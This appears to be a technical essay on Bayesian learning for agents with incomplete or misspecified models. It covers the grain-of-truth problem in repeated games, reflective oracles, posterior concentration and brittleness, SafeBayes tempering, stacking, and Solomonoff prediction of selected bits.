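Step 1 of Kosoy's argument isn't true of every mixture. Laplace's rule averages over all possible biases of a coin, including biases that no program can compute, by working out a single fraction. But it gives no particular bias a positive weight. When a mixture gives positive weight w to one definite infinite sequence, something close to step 1 holds. The probability the mixture assigns to the sequence's bits so far can't fall below w, so its forecasts of later bits in the sequence approach certainty. After some finite stretch, always taking the likelier bit generates the rest of the sequence, so apart from that stretch, the sequence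 is hardly harder to compute than the mixture.

A commenter on Gelb's post objected that a problem can be easy to learn even though its hypotheses are hard to compute. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every graph (a set of points, some of which are joined by lines). One hypothesis is that the number is the size of the largest *clique*, a group of points that are all joined to one another. The other is that it is the size of the largest *independent set*, a group in which no two points are joined. No one knows an efficient way to compute either number for large graphs. But a learner that can choose its graphs can ask for the number assigned to a graph with n points in which every pair is joined. The first hypothesis gives n and the second gives 1, so a single answer shows which is correct. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole class of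 hypotheses, not on how hard each one is to compute.

The respondent in the thread accepted the example but called such cases contrived, and found it extremely implausible that a class of hypotheses could be specifiable in practice, feasible to learn, and also contain an exact description of the real universe. The example also shows that a learner can identify a function without being able to predict with it. After its one question, the learner knows which function is correct but still can't compute the number for a large arbitrary graph. This matters because an agent that averages over hypotheses needs their predictions.

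Step 3 is more open to question. An agent has to predict only its own observations, not the entire world. A harbour master's tide tables can be accurate without describing the harbour master. If an agent's observations don't depend on the details of its own computations, a simple distribution might describe them exactly. This exception doesn't apply to an agent if others around it model it, or if it has to predict its own future behaviour.

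### Players who model one another

Game theorists encountered this problem well before Kosoy. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, begins with beliefs about the others' strategies, and chooses a best response to those beliefs. If every player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, they all eventually predict play accurately. Their play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

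Some small classes of strategies meet this condition. One such class, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, contains the strategies that cooperate until a fixed round (which may be infinitely late) or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for ever. Whatever prior a player has over these strategies, its best response is also in the class, so two such players can have a grain of truth. But Leike and colleagues note that if the class is enlarged to include tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

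Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, asked whether players could secure a grain of truth just by being open to a wide and even-handed class of strategies, such as all those that a finite program can carry out. He required the class to treat the players alike and to stay the same under trivial changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.

In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss −1, and let s be a deterministic strategy that is a best response to the first player's beliefs. Some strategy s′ beats s in every round by computing the move s will make and showing the other side. It is only trivially more complicated than s, so if s belongs to the class, s′ does too. But the first player can't learn to predict s′ while following s. If it could, it would expect to lose every round with s, whereas tossing its penny would earn 0 on average,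 so s would not be a best response. So if players can learn to predict every strategy in the class, their best responses must lie outside it.

Randomising doesn't avoid the problem. If a randomised strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it might play, and Nachbar requires the class to contain at least one of these. He concludes that when a limit on complexity defines the class, a player's best response exceeds the limit. This conclusion closely resembles Kosoy's second step. Nachbar claims only that open-minded beliefs can't guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction must fail in practice.

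Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, obtained a more drastic result by making payoffs slightly uncertain. In some very simple games of this kind, the players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose we add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff in matching pennies. A rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly equal value, which now has probability zero, so both players act deterministically. If each could predict the other, the one due to lose would switch actions.

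### Reflective oracles

These results left open whether any large class of strategies contains the best responses to beliefs about the strategies in that class. Leike and colleagues constructed such a class using a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about whether a given randomised program outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than some number p. The program may also consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

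Random answers prevent a version of the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so neither answer is correct. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

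Some programs run forever without producing any output. The oracle assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1, so every program with access to the oracle yields a complete probability distribution. If we list all these programs and give each a positive weight, the resulting mixture can be computed using the oracle, so it is also on the list.

Programs with access to the oracle can also compute optimal strategies. Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B, whose expected values V(A) and V(B) lie between 0 and 1. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V(A) − V(B))/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. The agent chooses A if the oracle answers yes and B if it answers no. The oracle can answer at random only when the two values are equal, and then either action is optimal. A Bayesian agent can therefore give positive weight to a world that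 contains other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself.

The contrarian device from the copying-bits example is also much less effective if it has access to the agent's forecasts only through the oracle. It queries the oracle on whether the agent's probability for a one is above 1/2, and when that probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer randomly. The agent's hypotheses now include the device, with some weight w. Each bit that the device sets with certainty against the forecast adds at least 1 bit to the agent's log loss, so the expected number of such bits is at most log₂(1/w).

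*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains how the construction avoids the earlier impossibility results. Nachbar's argument requires each randomised strategy to have a deterministic counterpart in the class, but some strategies that use the oracle have none. Foster and Young's argument requires arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, which a countable class of games doesn't allow. The oracle can also make two actions exactly equal in value, so that rational players do randomise.

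Wyeth and colleagues also prove that Bayesian players with such beliefs approach a Nash equilibrium when they know which game they are repeating, which the 2016 paper had not fully established. If they don't know the game, dogmatic priors can still stop them from exploring, so both papers turn to Thompson sampling. An agent using this method draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Such agents explore enough to approach an equilibrium even in an unknown game.

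No program can compute a reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that come arbitrarily close to the right answers, but without ever indicating how close they are. The program of Leike and colleagues builds longer and longer tables of provisional answers, tests each table by running the programs the answers are about for a limited number of steps, and backtracks when it can't extend a table consistently. An agent that must act by a deadline has to stop at some table, and the contrarian device can again defeat its forecasts. Reflective oracles therefore show that self-reference alone doesn't rule out a grain of truth, but they don't give one to an agent with limited computing time.

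All the players must also use the same oracle, since different oracles may settle ties and unfinished programs differently. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but speculate that it might be reasonable for people who share a culture or for the parts of a single mind.

### Hypotheses close to the truth

An agent can sometimes converge to the truth using hypotheses that are only close to it. A distribution is in the *support* of a prior if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. A uniform prior over a coin's bias gives no particular bias positive probability, but every bias is in its support, and Laplace's rule converges to the true bias. In other cases, having the truth in the support is not enough.

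Let P_k be the hypothesis that the first k odd bits are fair coin tosses and all later odd bits are zeros. Give P₁, P₂, P₃, … weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose all the odd bits are in fact fair coin tosses. Then no P_k is true, but each P_k agrees with the truth about the first k odd bits, so for any finite number of odd bits, some hypothesis on the list matches the truth that far. In this sense the truth is in the support of the prior.

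Suppose the agent has just seen a one in the n-th odd position. This rules out every P_k with k below n, and the remaining hypotheses all gave the history the same probability. P_n now has half the remaining weight and predicts with certainty that the next odd bit is a zero. The other hypotheses assign probability 1/2 to a one. The agent's probability of a one is therefore 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, and it is lower after a run of zeros. From the second odd bit onwards, the agent never assigns a probability above 1/4 to a one, although about half of the odd bits are ones.

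Statisticians have found similar failures even for independent observations from a fixed distribution. In 1963 David Freedman constructed a prior over distributions on the whole numbers that had the true distribution in its support. The true distribution was geometric with parameter 1/4, but as the data accumulated, the agent became certain that the parameter was 3/4. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found that Bayesian estimates could also fail in the more ordinary problem of locating the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. Such failures can't occur when the observations are independent and have only finitely many possible values.

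### Certainty of one's own success

The philosopher Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that Bayesian agents are wrongly certain that they will avoid failure. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, explains the argument with an agent that watches an endless sequence of bits and asks whether it is periodic. The agent succeeds if its probability that the sequence is periodic eventually moves to the correct side of 1/2 and stays there. It is open-minded if, after any finite history, some continuation would take that probability above 1/2 and another would take it below.

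If an agent is open-minded about a proposition, one can construct a sequence on which it fails by alternating forever between continuations that take its probability for the proposition above 1/2 and continuations that take it below. Yet the agent initially assigns probability zero to the set of all such sequences. This is because, under any single prior of the standard kind, an agent's probability for a proposition about the sequence converges, with probability 1, to 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The merging theorem gives no independent reassurance, because, as *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out, the theorem's Bayesian interpretation concerns only what a Bayesian believes about future forecasts.

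Belot adds that the sequences on which an open-minded agent succeeds form a *meagre* set, which means a topologically small one. But a meagre set can have probability 1, as the set of sequences in which the proportion of ones tends to 1/2 does when a fair coin generates the sequence. The topological size of the failure set is therefore a weak reason to expect failure. Belot's argument is stronger when something in the world responds to the agent's forecasts and so could produce exactly the sequences that the agent has ruled out.

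Weatherson replies that the argument doesn't extend to agents with a set of priors. He counts such an agent as successful only if, from some time on, every prior in the set is on the correct side of 1/2. He then constructs a set in which each prior assigns half its probability to sequences on which the agent as a whole fails. The agent remains open-minded, but it gives its own failure a probability of at least 1/2.

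Weatherson grants that no rational person would hold this particular set of priors, and he uses it only to prove that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible. The modesty also disappears once the data contain enough repetition, because the set then shrinks to a single prior and the agent is again certain that it will succeed.

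## What does a Bayesian mixture do when every completion is false?

A prior is misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. The agent still updates by Bayes' rule, which for two hypotheses P and Q means

log(weight of Q / weight of P) = log(ratio of their prior weights) + (total log loss of P − total log loss of Q).

Apart from the prior, then, the weights depend only on accumulated log loss. If one hypothesis is true, the weights are also a guide to the truth. If all are false, the weight goes to whichever has the lowest loss so far, and its loss may be lowest because it predicts some feature the agent doesn't care about.

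### The closest false hypothesis

Suppose first that the observations are independent draws from a true distribution T. The expected log loss of a hypothesis P on each observation is the entropy of T plus the KL divergence of P from T. The entropy is the same for every hypothesis, so hypotheses differ in expected loss only through their KL divergence. By the law of large numbers, the gap in total loss between two hypotheses grows in proportion to the number of observations, and the weight of the worse one shrinks exponentially.

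Robert Berk showed in 1966 that the posterior (the weights after updating) concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest KL divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to very large classes of hypotheses under two main conditions. The prior must give enough weight to hypotheses near the closest one, and the class must not be too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples showing that the first condition isn't enough by itself.

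The closest hypothesis can be accurate enough for one question and very inaccurate for another. In one of Kleijn and van der Vaart's applications, the agent estimates an unknown curve from noisy measurements and wrongly assumes that the noise is normally distributed. Under their conditions, it still finds the right curve. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) consider an agent that fits a normal distribution to data of some other shape. It learns the correct mean and standard deviation, but the true probability of an observation at least six standard deviations from the mean can be about 14 million times what the fitted distribution implies.

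More data won't generally correct this. By contrast, the influence of a badly chosen prior over a finite number of parameters fades as data accumulate, as Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Jewson adds that a misspecified agent can be wrong about how much it knows. For example, suppose the odd bits of the copying-bits sequence are independent tosses of a biased coin, and an agent treats all the bits as independent tosses of that coin. Its estimate of the bias converges to the right value. But after *n* pairs it counts 2*n* independent observations when it has only *n*, so its posterior standard deviation is too small by a factor of √2. For large *n*, its 95% intervals contain the true bias only about 83% of the time.

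It's also unclear what the weights mean if the agent knows that every hypothesis is false, since they can't be probabilities of being true. Jewson's review recommends an interpretation by Pier Giovanni Bissiri and colleagues. Of all the ways to distribute weight over the hypotheses, the posterior is the distribution *q* that minimises

(average total log loss of the hypotheses under *q*) + (KL divergence of *q* from the prior).

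When every completion is false, the posterior is a compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. This justifies using Bayes' rule even though no hypothesis is true, but only for an agent that accepts log loss as the measure of fit.

### How a mixture can lose a true rule

Log loss adds up over everything the agent observes, so success on the free features can outweigh failure on the features that the incomplete model describes. Suppose the even bits always copy the odd ones, and the odd bits are independent with a 90% chance of being a one. The agent has two hypotheses, with equal prior weight:

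- P: each even bit copies the bit before it with probability 0.99, and the odd bits are fair coin tosses.
- Q: each even bit copies the bit before it with probability 0.7, and each odd bit is a one with probability 0.9.

P is nearly right about the rule and wrong about the free bits. Q is right about the free bits and badly wrong about the rule. Their expected log losses in bits are:

| | Odd bit | Even bit | Whole pair |
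|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.4690 | 0 | 0.4690 |
| P | 1 | 0.0145 | 1.0145 |
| Q | 0.4690 | 0.5146 | 0.9836 |

Q has the lower loss by about 0.031 bits per pair. After 1,000 pairs, the even bits favour P by 500 bits and the odd bits favour Q by about 531, so Q leads by 31 bits on average, which corresponds to odds of about two billion to one. But the standard deviation of the lead is about 30 bits, so the probability that Q is ahead is only about 84%. After 10,000 pairs, that probability is above 99.9%.

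As Q comes to dominate the mixture, the agent's probability that the next even bit will be a copy settles at 0.7, although every even bit so far has been a copy. The agent therefore declines a bet that costs 0.8 and pays 1 if the next pair matches, even though the bet is worth 1 under every completion of the copying rule. A hypothesis that combined P's even bits with Q's odd bits would predict better than either, but this prior doesn't include it.

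What the agent concludes about the rule depends on how P and Q happened to fill in the free bits. In the long run, Q gets nearly all the weight only if more than about 89% of the odd bits are ones. If 88% are, P gets it instead and the forecast for the copied bit settles at 0.99, even though the evidence about copying is the same in both cases. This seems to me a more serious problem for averaging than an arbitrary initial weight, because here more evidence makes the agent more confident in the worse forecast of the rule.

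### Dependent observations

In the P and Q example, the pairs are independent, but an incomplete model doesn't guarantee independence. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proved under two substantial assumptions that the posterior can still concentrate on the closest hypotheses when the observations depend on one another in complicated ways.

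One assumption is that each hypothesis's average log loss per step, relative to that of the true distribution, converges to a limit, which plays the role of the KL divergence. The other assumption limits the prior weight of hypotheses whose averages converge slowly. For example, the hypothesis that the agent's whole history so far will repeat forever gives that history probability 1, so no other hypothesis fits it better, although this one will probably fail soon. At each later time, a new hypothesis of this kind fits the longer history perfectly. If the prior gives these hypotheses too much weight, the posterior can keep moving from one to the next.

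How little weight they may have depends on how far the best hypothesis is from the truth, which the agent doesn't know. Shalizi therefore says that, at least with his techniques, conditions on the prior alone can't guarantee convergence. He also calls one of his technical conditions "frankly annoying" because it is awkward to check.

When the assumptions hold, an agent can predict well even though its weights never settle. In Shalizi's example, a random process produces blocks of ones whose length is always even, separated by blocks of zeros of any length. Each of the agent's hypotheses predicts the next bit from a fixed number of previous bits and gives both values nonzero probability. All of them are false, because whether a block of ones can end depends on whether its length so far is even, and a block can be longer than any fixed memory. No hypothesis is closest to the truth, since a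 longer memory always allows a better one. The posterior shifts towards hypotheses with ever longer memories, and the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. The agent still always gives some probability to a single one between two zeros, which can never occur.

This is an encouraging case for averaging, but it depends both on hypotheses that come arbitrarily close to the truth and on a stable process. An incomplete model gives no reason to expect its free features to be stable.

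### Weights that never settle

Even a simple process can keep the weights moving if two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the odd bits are tosses of a fair coin, and the agent's only hypotheses are that the probability of a 1 is 1/4 or 3/4. Each 1 triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and each 0 divides them by three. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a random walk. It returns to zero infinitely often, but its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses, a surplus of ten 1s over 0s is ordinary, and it gives odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, for a hypothesis that is no closer to the truth than the other.

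Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, analyse the same walk with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8. They point out that an agent with this prior will often be strongly convinced that one of two equally bad hypotheses is better. This conviction affects the agent's decisions. If U is good when the next odd bit is a one, B is worth 0.55 and the agent should take A, but while it favours 3/4, it values B at about 0.775 and takes it.

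Including every bias between 1/4 and 3/4 would solve this problem, because the true bias would then be in the support of the prior. But a continuous range of biases doesn't help if the sequence has no stable frequency. Gelb's post *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* compares two deterministic sequences under Laplace's rule. If ones and zeros alternate, the forecast converges to 1/2, which is the best forecast in the class but misses a perfectly predictable pattern.

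In the other sequence, the runs double in length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the next bit is 1 is 6/9 (0.67) after 7 bits, 6/17 (0.35) after 15, 22/33 (0.67) after 31 and 22/65 (0.34) after 63. It keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3 forever. At the end of each run, the agent assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the value that has just been repeating, but the next run contains only the other value and is longer than the whole history so far. If the agent always guesses the likelier value, it is wrong for roughly the first third of every run. A forecaster that repeated the previous bit would be wrong only once per run.

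If the odd bits follow this pattern, the copying-bits sequence still obeys its rule, but Shalizi's first assumption fails. A hypothesis with a fixed bias other than 1/2 predicts well during one run and badly during the next, and its average log loss never converges.

### When the agent's actions produce the data

Instability can also come from the agent itself. Suppose U is good on days when a ship arrives in the harbour, and action B includes a mooring fee that keeps some ships away. Ships arrive on 70% of days when the harbour master takes A and on 40% of days when he takes B. He records every arrival but assumes that his choice has no effect on arrivals, and estimates a single frequency by Laplace's rule.

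While he takes A, his estimate rises towards 0.7. Once it passes 5/9, he switches to B, fewer ships arrive, and the estimate falls until he switches back. The estimate converges to 5/9, but he never stops switching between A and B. In the long run he takes A on about 52% of days and earns an average of about 0.53, whereas taking A every day would earn 0.6. Yaw Nyarko published an early study of such cycles among misspecified learners in 1991.

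Now suppose that B attracts ships instead, so that they arrive on 40% of days under A and 70% under B. If he mostly takes A at first, his estimate approaches 0.4, he values B at 0.46, and he stays with A, although he would value B at 0.73 if he had tried it for long enough. If he starts with B, his estimate approaches 0.7 and he stays with B. Either choice produces data that seem to justify it, so his prior and early luck determine which he ends up with, even if he has no dogmatic belief that trying B would be disastrous.

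Economists describe such resting points as Berk-Nash equilibria (*Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, 2014). An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that gives weight only to the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured on the data that the action produces. The action an agent chooses based on its beliefs can therefore change which hypotheses are closest.

Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, proved that an agent's behaviour can settle only on a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the action is optimal under every hypothesis tied for closest. The random walk between 1/4 and 3/4 suggests why. If the weights keep swinging between tied hypotheses, an action that is optimal under only one of them won't last. They also proved that when the agent believes its actions don't affect the outcomes,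 as the harbour master does, its behaviour has a positive probability of settling on any given sufficiently strict equilibrium, whatever the agent's initial beliefs.

These models can represent familiar mistakes. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) mentions a model by Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack in which an agent's overconfidence distorts what it learns about a quantity that determines its best action.

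### Good log loss and bad predictions

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments concern a different failure, in which the closest hypothesis would serve the agent well but the posterior doesn't concentrate on it. They used linear regression, which predicts a quantity *y* from a weighted sum of other quantities, called covariates. The standard version assumes normal noise with the same variance everywhere. Their prior covered models with 0 to 50 covariates, or up to 100 in a second set of experiments.

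For each data point, they simulated a fair coin toss. On tails, they drew every covariate from a standard normal distribution and set *y* to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, they set *y* and all the covariates to zero. The assumption of constant noise is false because half the points have no noise. Even so, the closest hypothesis has exactly the right four coefficients, and no other predictor has a lower expected squared error. For comparison, they also generated data with constant noise.

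Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. With constant noise, Bayesian averaging did very well, and extra covariates did no harm. With the mixed data, the average squared error was about three times the optimum until the sample reached 100 points. The posterior favoured models with too many covariates, and the agent underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but much later with 100 covariates available than with 50. They think this strongly suggests that with infinitely many covariates it would never recover, though they don't prove it.

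The result looks paradoxical, because a mixture's total log loss can't be much higher than that of its best hypothesis. There is no contradiction, because the mixture here has a lower log loss than any single hypothesis. Regression functions with many unnecessary covariates agree at the zero points and disagree elsewhere, so their average forecast is narrow at the zero points and wide elsewhere. This resembles the uneven noise, which no single hypothesis can represent. Combining these individually poor functions lowers the mixture's log loss but raises its squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about log loss.

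They also argue that this can't happen with a convex class of hypotheses, because the class would already contain the mixture. But for regression, a convex class would have to allow the noise to be any mixture of normal distributions, which they consider impractical.

Their remedy is to slow the updating down. The agent raises each hypothesis's probability for the data to a power η, called the *learning rate*, before multiplying it by the prior weight. A rate of 1 is ordinary Bayes, and a rate of 0 means that the agent never learns. Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data in three steps:

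1. For each candidate rate, it goes through the observations in order and updates the weights at that rate.
2. Before each update, it records the average log loss of the individual hypotheses on the next observation, using the current weights.
3. It selects the rate with the lowest total.

The average in step 2 is higher than the log loss of the average forecast when the hypotheses disagree, so combining bad hypotheses into a good forecast does not improve a posterior's score. Choosing η by the mixture's log loss, as a Bayesian naturally might, failed in the experiments.

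SafeBayes did far better than ordinary Bayes on the mixed data. When the noise was constant, it did only slightly worse in the main experiments. In a simpler demonstration with polynomial curves and 100 data points, it selected a learning rate of about 0.4. Standard alternatives to Bayesian averaging, including several forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with the mixed data. Ordinary Bayes failed less badly when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose their data to cause trouble, and say further study is needed to find out whether similar failures occur in real data.

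### Brittleness

In simple problems, a prior that is almost right produces conclusions that are almost right. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag of 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the rest are fair. If someone picks a coin at random and tosses ten heads in a row, the probability that it is the unfair coin is about 0.91. Miscounting the coins by two, or slightly misjudging how fair they are, barely changes this probability.

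They show that this robustness can disappear when the observations are continuous quantities recorded with high precision. Two agents with arbitrarily similar models can then reach opposite conclusions from the same data, no matter how much of it they see.

Suppose, for example, that every hypothesis gives each exact reading a probability of at most one in a billion, and the agent has ten readings. Now suppose we take any hypothesis, however implausible, and move a thousandth of its probability onto those ten readings in equal shares. No event's probability changes by more than 0.001, but the altered hypothesis now gives each reading a probability of at least 1/10,000, at least 100,000 times what any other hypothesis gives it. Over ten independent readings, its likelihood is at least 10⁵⁰ times that of any other hypothesis, which is enough to overcome almost any prior.

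The obvious objection is that this alteration can only be made after seeing the data. An agent that fixed its prior in advance would need extraordinary luck to choose the altered one. The theorem therefore shows how far conclusions could differ among similar priors, not how far they are likely to differ. The statistician Larry Wasserman, however, still considered the challenge unanswered in *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013).

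Later work has focused on what counts as a similar prior. The alteration above changes the probability of events only slightly, but it multiplies the likelihood of each reading by at least 100,000. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) instead measures changes in the logarithm of the likelihood. By that measure, sufficiently small changes in the model alter the posterior by at most a fixed multiple of their size. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) proves a bound of this type for changes in the prior that need not be small.

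The multiple can be large, though. The 2019 paper found that its bounds weaken as the posterior concentrates. In *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, Cvetković and Lie (2025) proved that the sensitivity itself also increases in general. An agent that has learned a great deal from its data is therefore more exposed to small errors in its model.

Brittleness also depends on which priors the agent regards as possible. Owhadi and Scovel (2015) explain in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that conclusions are robust if the candidate priors differ in only finitely many respects. They are brittle if the agent specifies only finitely many features of the prior and leaves everything else open. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) argues that the second case is a more reasonable description of an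 agent with finite information.

A prior with only finitely many specified features is itself an incomplete model. The brittleness theorems show that its completions can lead to conclusions that differ as much as possible, however much data is observed. This is a reason to distrust a conclusion drawn from one arbitrary completion, but it is an equal problem for an agent that keeps all the completions, because its range of conclusions may never narrow.

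### Repairs and their limits

Updating with a learning rate produces a *tempered posterior*, which corrects some errors exactly. The agent that mistook copied bits for independent tosses counted every observation twice, so a learning rate of 1/2 halves its effective number of observations and gives its intervals the right width. Jewson lists several other ways to choose the rate, some of which aim for intervals with the right coverage over repeated samples. However, a single rate can't always correct the uncertainty about every parameter. If an agent double-counts the evidence about one feature but not another, the right rate for the first is too low for the second.

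Tempering doesn't restore the lost copying rule. It multiplies every difference in log loss by the same number, so Q stays ahead. At a rate of 0.4, Q's expected lead after 1,000 pairs falls from 31 bits to about 12. In the random walk between 1/4 and 3/4, a fixed rate makes the swings smaller, but they still grow without limit. With runs of doubling length, Laplace's rule still swings between 1/3 and 2/3, but the prior takes longer to fade.

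Another repair is to replace log loss with a loss that reflects the agent's purpose. An agent that cares only about the even bits could score P and Q on those bits alone. P would then lead by 500 bits after 1,000 pairs, and the forecast for the copied bit would approach 0.99. Replacing log loss can also protect against outliers. Log loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to an observation approaches zero, so one extreme observation can ruin the score of an otherwise good hypothesis. Jewson describes alternatives that limit this effect.

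These methods require the agent to know in advance which errors matter. The agent must also choose a scale for the loss, because doubling the loss doubles the speed of learning without changing which hypothesis is best. Log loss has a natural scale, since probabilities must sum to 1, but other losses don't. According to Jewson, the resulting weights aren't guaranteed to be a meaningful measure of uncertainty until the agent calibrates that scale.

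With *stacking*, the agent chooses the weights that would have given the best combined forecasts, rather than weighting each hypothesis by how well it has predicted by itself. Yuling Yao and colleagues adapted the method to Bayesian predictive distributions in 2018, using forecasts of each observation made from all the others. Jewson's review cites several papers from 2024 and 2025 that continue in this direction by redefining the posterior to take account of its predictions.

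Stacking solves the fair-coin problem because the best combination of 1/4 and 3/4 gives each a weight of 1/2, so the forecast converges to 1/2 instead of wandering. Stacking doesn't solve the doubling-runs problem, because the weights that worked best in the past keep changing.

Stacking P and Q helps only partly. If the agent combines their forecasts for whole pairs, the best long-run weights are about 0.32 for P and 0.68 for Q. The expected log loss falls to 0.920 bits per pair, lower than for either hypothesis alone. The probability of a copy rises from 0.7 to about 0.79, still too low for the agent to accept the bet at 0.8. With a single set of weights, the agent can't use P's forecast for the even bits and Q's for the odd bits.

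## Can a mixture still learn the part that the model gets right?

The mixture of P and Q lost the copying rule because its prior contained no hypothesis that was right about both the even and the odd bits. Adding hypotheses may not solve this, because the odd bits may follow no pattern that a program can describe, in which case every completion in the mixture is false. A mixture can still keep the rule if it contains one hypothesis that is right about the even bits and predicts the odd bits as well as the mixture itself does. The strongest technical reply to the case against averaging concerns whether a mixture can contain such a hypothesis.

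### Solomonoff's mixture and the copied bits

Marcus Hutter asked in 2004 whether Solomonoff's mixture would learn to predict the even bits of a sequence if each even bit copied the bit before it and the odd bits were arbitrary. The question matters for practical tasks such as recognising printed characters, where a program receives an image, predicts its label, and then receives the correct label. The labels may depend on the images in a simple way even if no computable process generates the images.

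The answer took several years to find, and it depends on how one defines the mixture. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) begins with the usual definition, in which the mixture M gives a finite string x the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with x. Some of these programs print x and then halt or loop forever, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). The difference is the probability that the sequence ends after x, although the real sequence never ends. Solomonoff's normalised version removes this probability by dividing M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum at every step.

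Without normalisation, M can fail to learn the copying rule. The counterexample uses M's own forecasts to choose the odd bits:

1. Pick a number n, start with an empty string z, and run a program that approximates M from below.
2. Whenever the approximation for z0 or z1 rises above 2^(−n), extend z by the other bit.
3. Each extension leaves behind more than 2^(−n) of probability, so the process stops after fewer than 2^n extensions. From then on, neither continuation of z has a probability above 2^(−n).
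4. The string z itself is much more probable, because a short program that contains n can carry out the same steps and print z. Its probability is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), where K(n), the length of the shortest program for n, is at most about 2 log₂ n.

The probability that z continues at all is therefore at most a constant times 2^(1 − n + K(n)). Ignoring constants, this is about two in a million for n = 30. The full counterexample is a sequence made by joining infinitely many such strings, each with n large enough to outweigh the earlier ones, and then writing every bit twice. A program that prints the original string and stops corresponds to a program that prints the doubled string and stops just before the last copy. So infinitely often, just before an even-numbered bit, M gives a substantial probability to the sequence ending there, which keeps its probability for the copy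 below 1 by a fixed margin.

This failure is milder than it sounds, because the lost probability doesn't go to the wrong bit. M's probability for the right bit never falls below some positive constant, and its probability for the wrong bit becomes negligible in comparison. From some point on, an agent that always guessed the likelier bit would guess every even bit correctly.

The normalised mixture learns the copying rule and every other rule of the same kind. Let f be a program that always halts, and that reads the history and outputs 0, 1 or "no prediction". If f makes infinitely many predictions and all of them are right, then the mixture's probability for the right bit on those occasions tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

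A violation of the rule marks a definite place in the sequence, so the proof can convert any program that prints the true history followed by a wrong bit into one that prints exactly that string and halts. Programs that must also encode where their output ends receive a vanishing share of the total weight along any infinite sequence, so the wrong continuation's share vanishes too.

Lattimore and colleagues don't prove a rate of convergence. They suspect that the theorem fails for programs that abstain by running forever instead of announcing that they make no prediction. The theorem also covers only deterministic rules, so it doesn't apply if each even bit copies the bit before it with probability 0.9. They left open whether the normalised mixture's forecast converges to 0.9 in that case.

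### A market of gamblers

Kosoy's 2017 theorem covers probabilistic rules. For any finite or countably infinite list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true distribution satisfies, even if several are true at once. This holds even if an adversary chooses the free features after seeing the forecasts.

The forecaster sets the prices in an imaginary betting market. Gamblers bet at those prices, and the forecaster looks for prices at which the gamblers as a group can't profit. This method builds on work by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and on an earlier idea called defensive forecasting.

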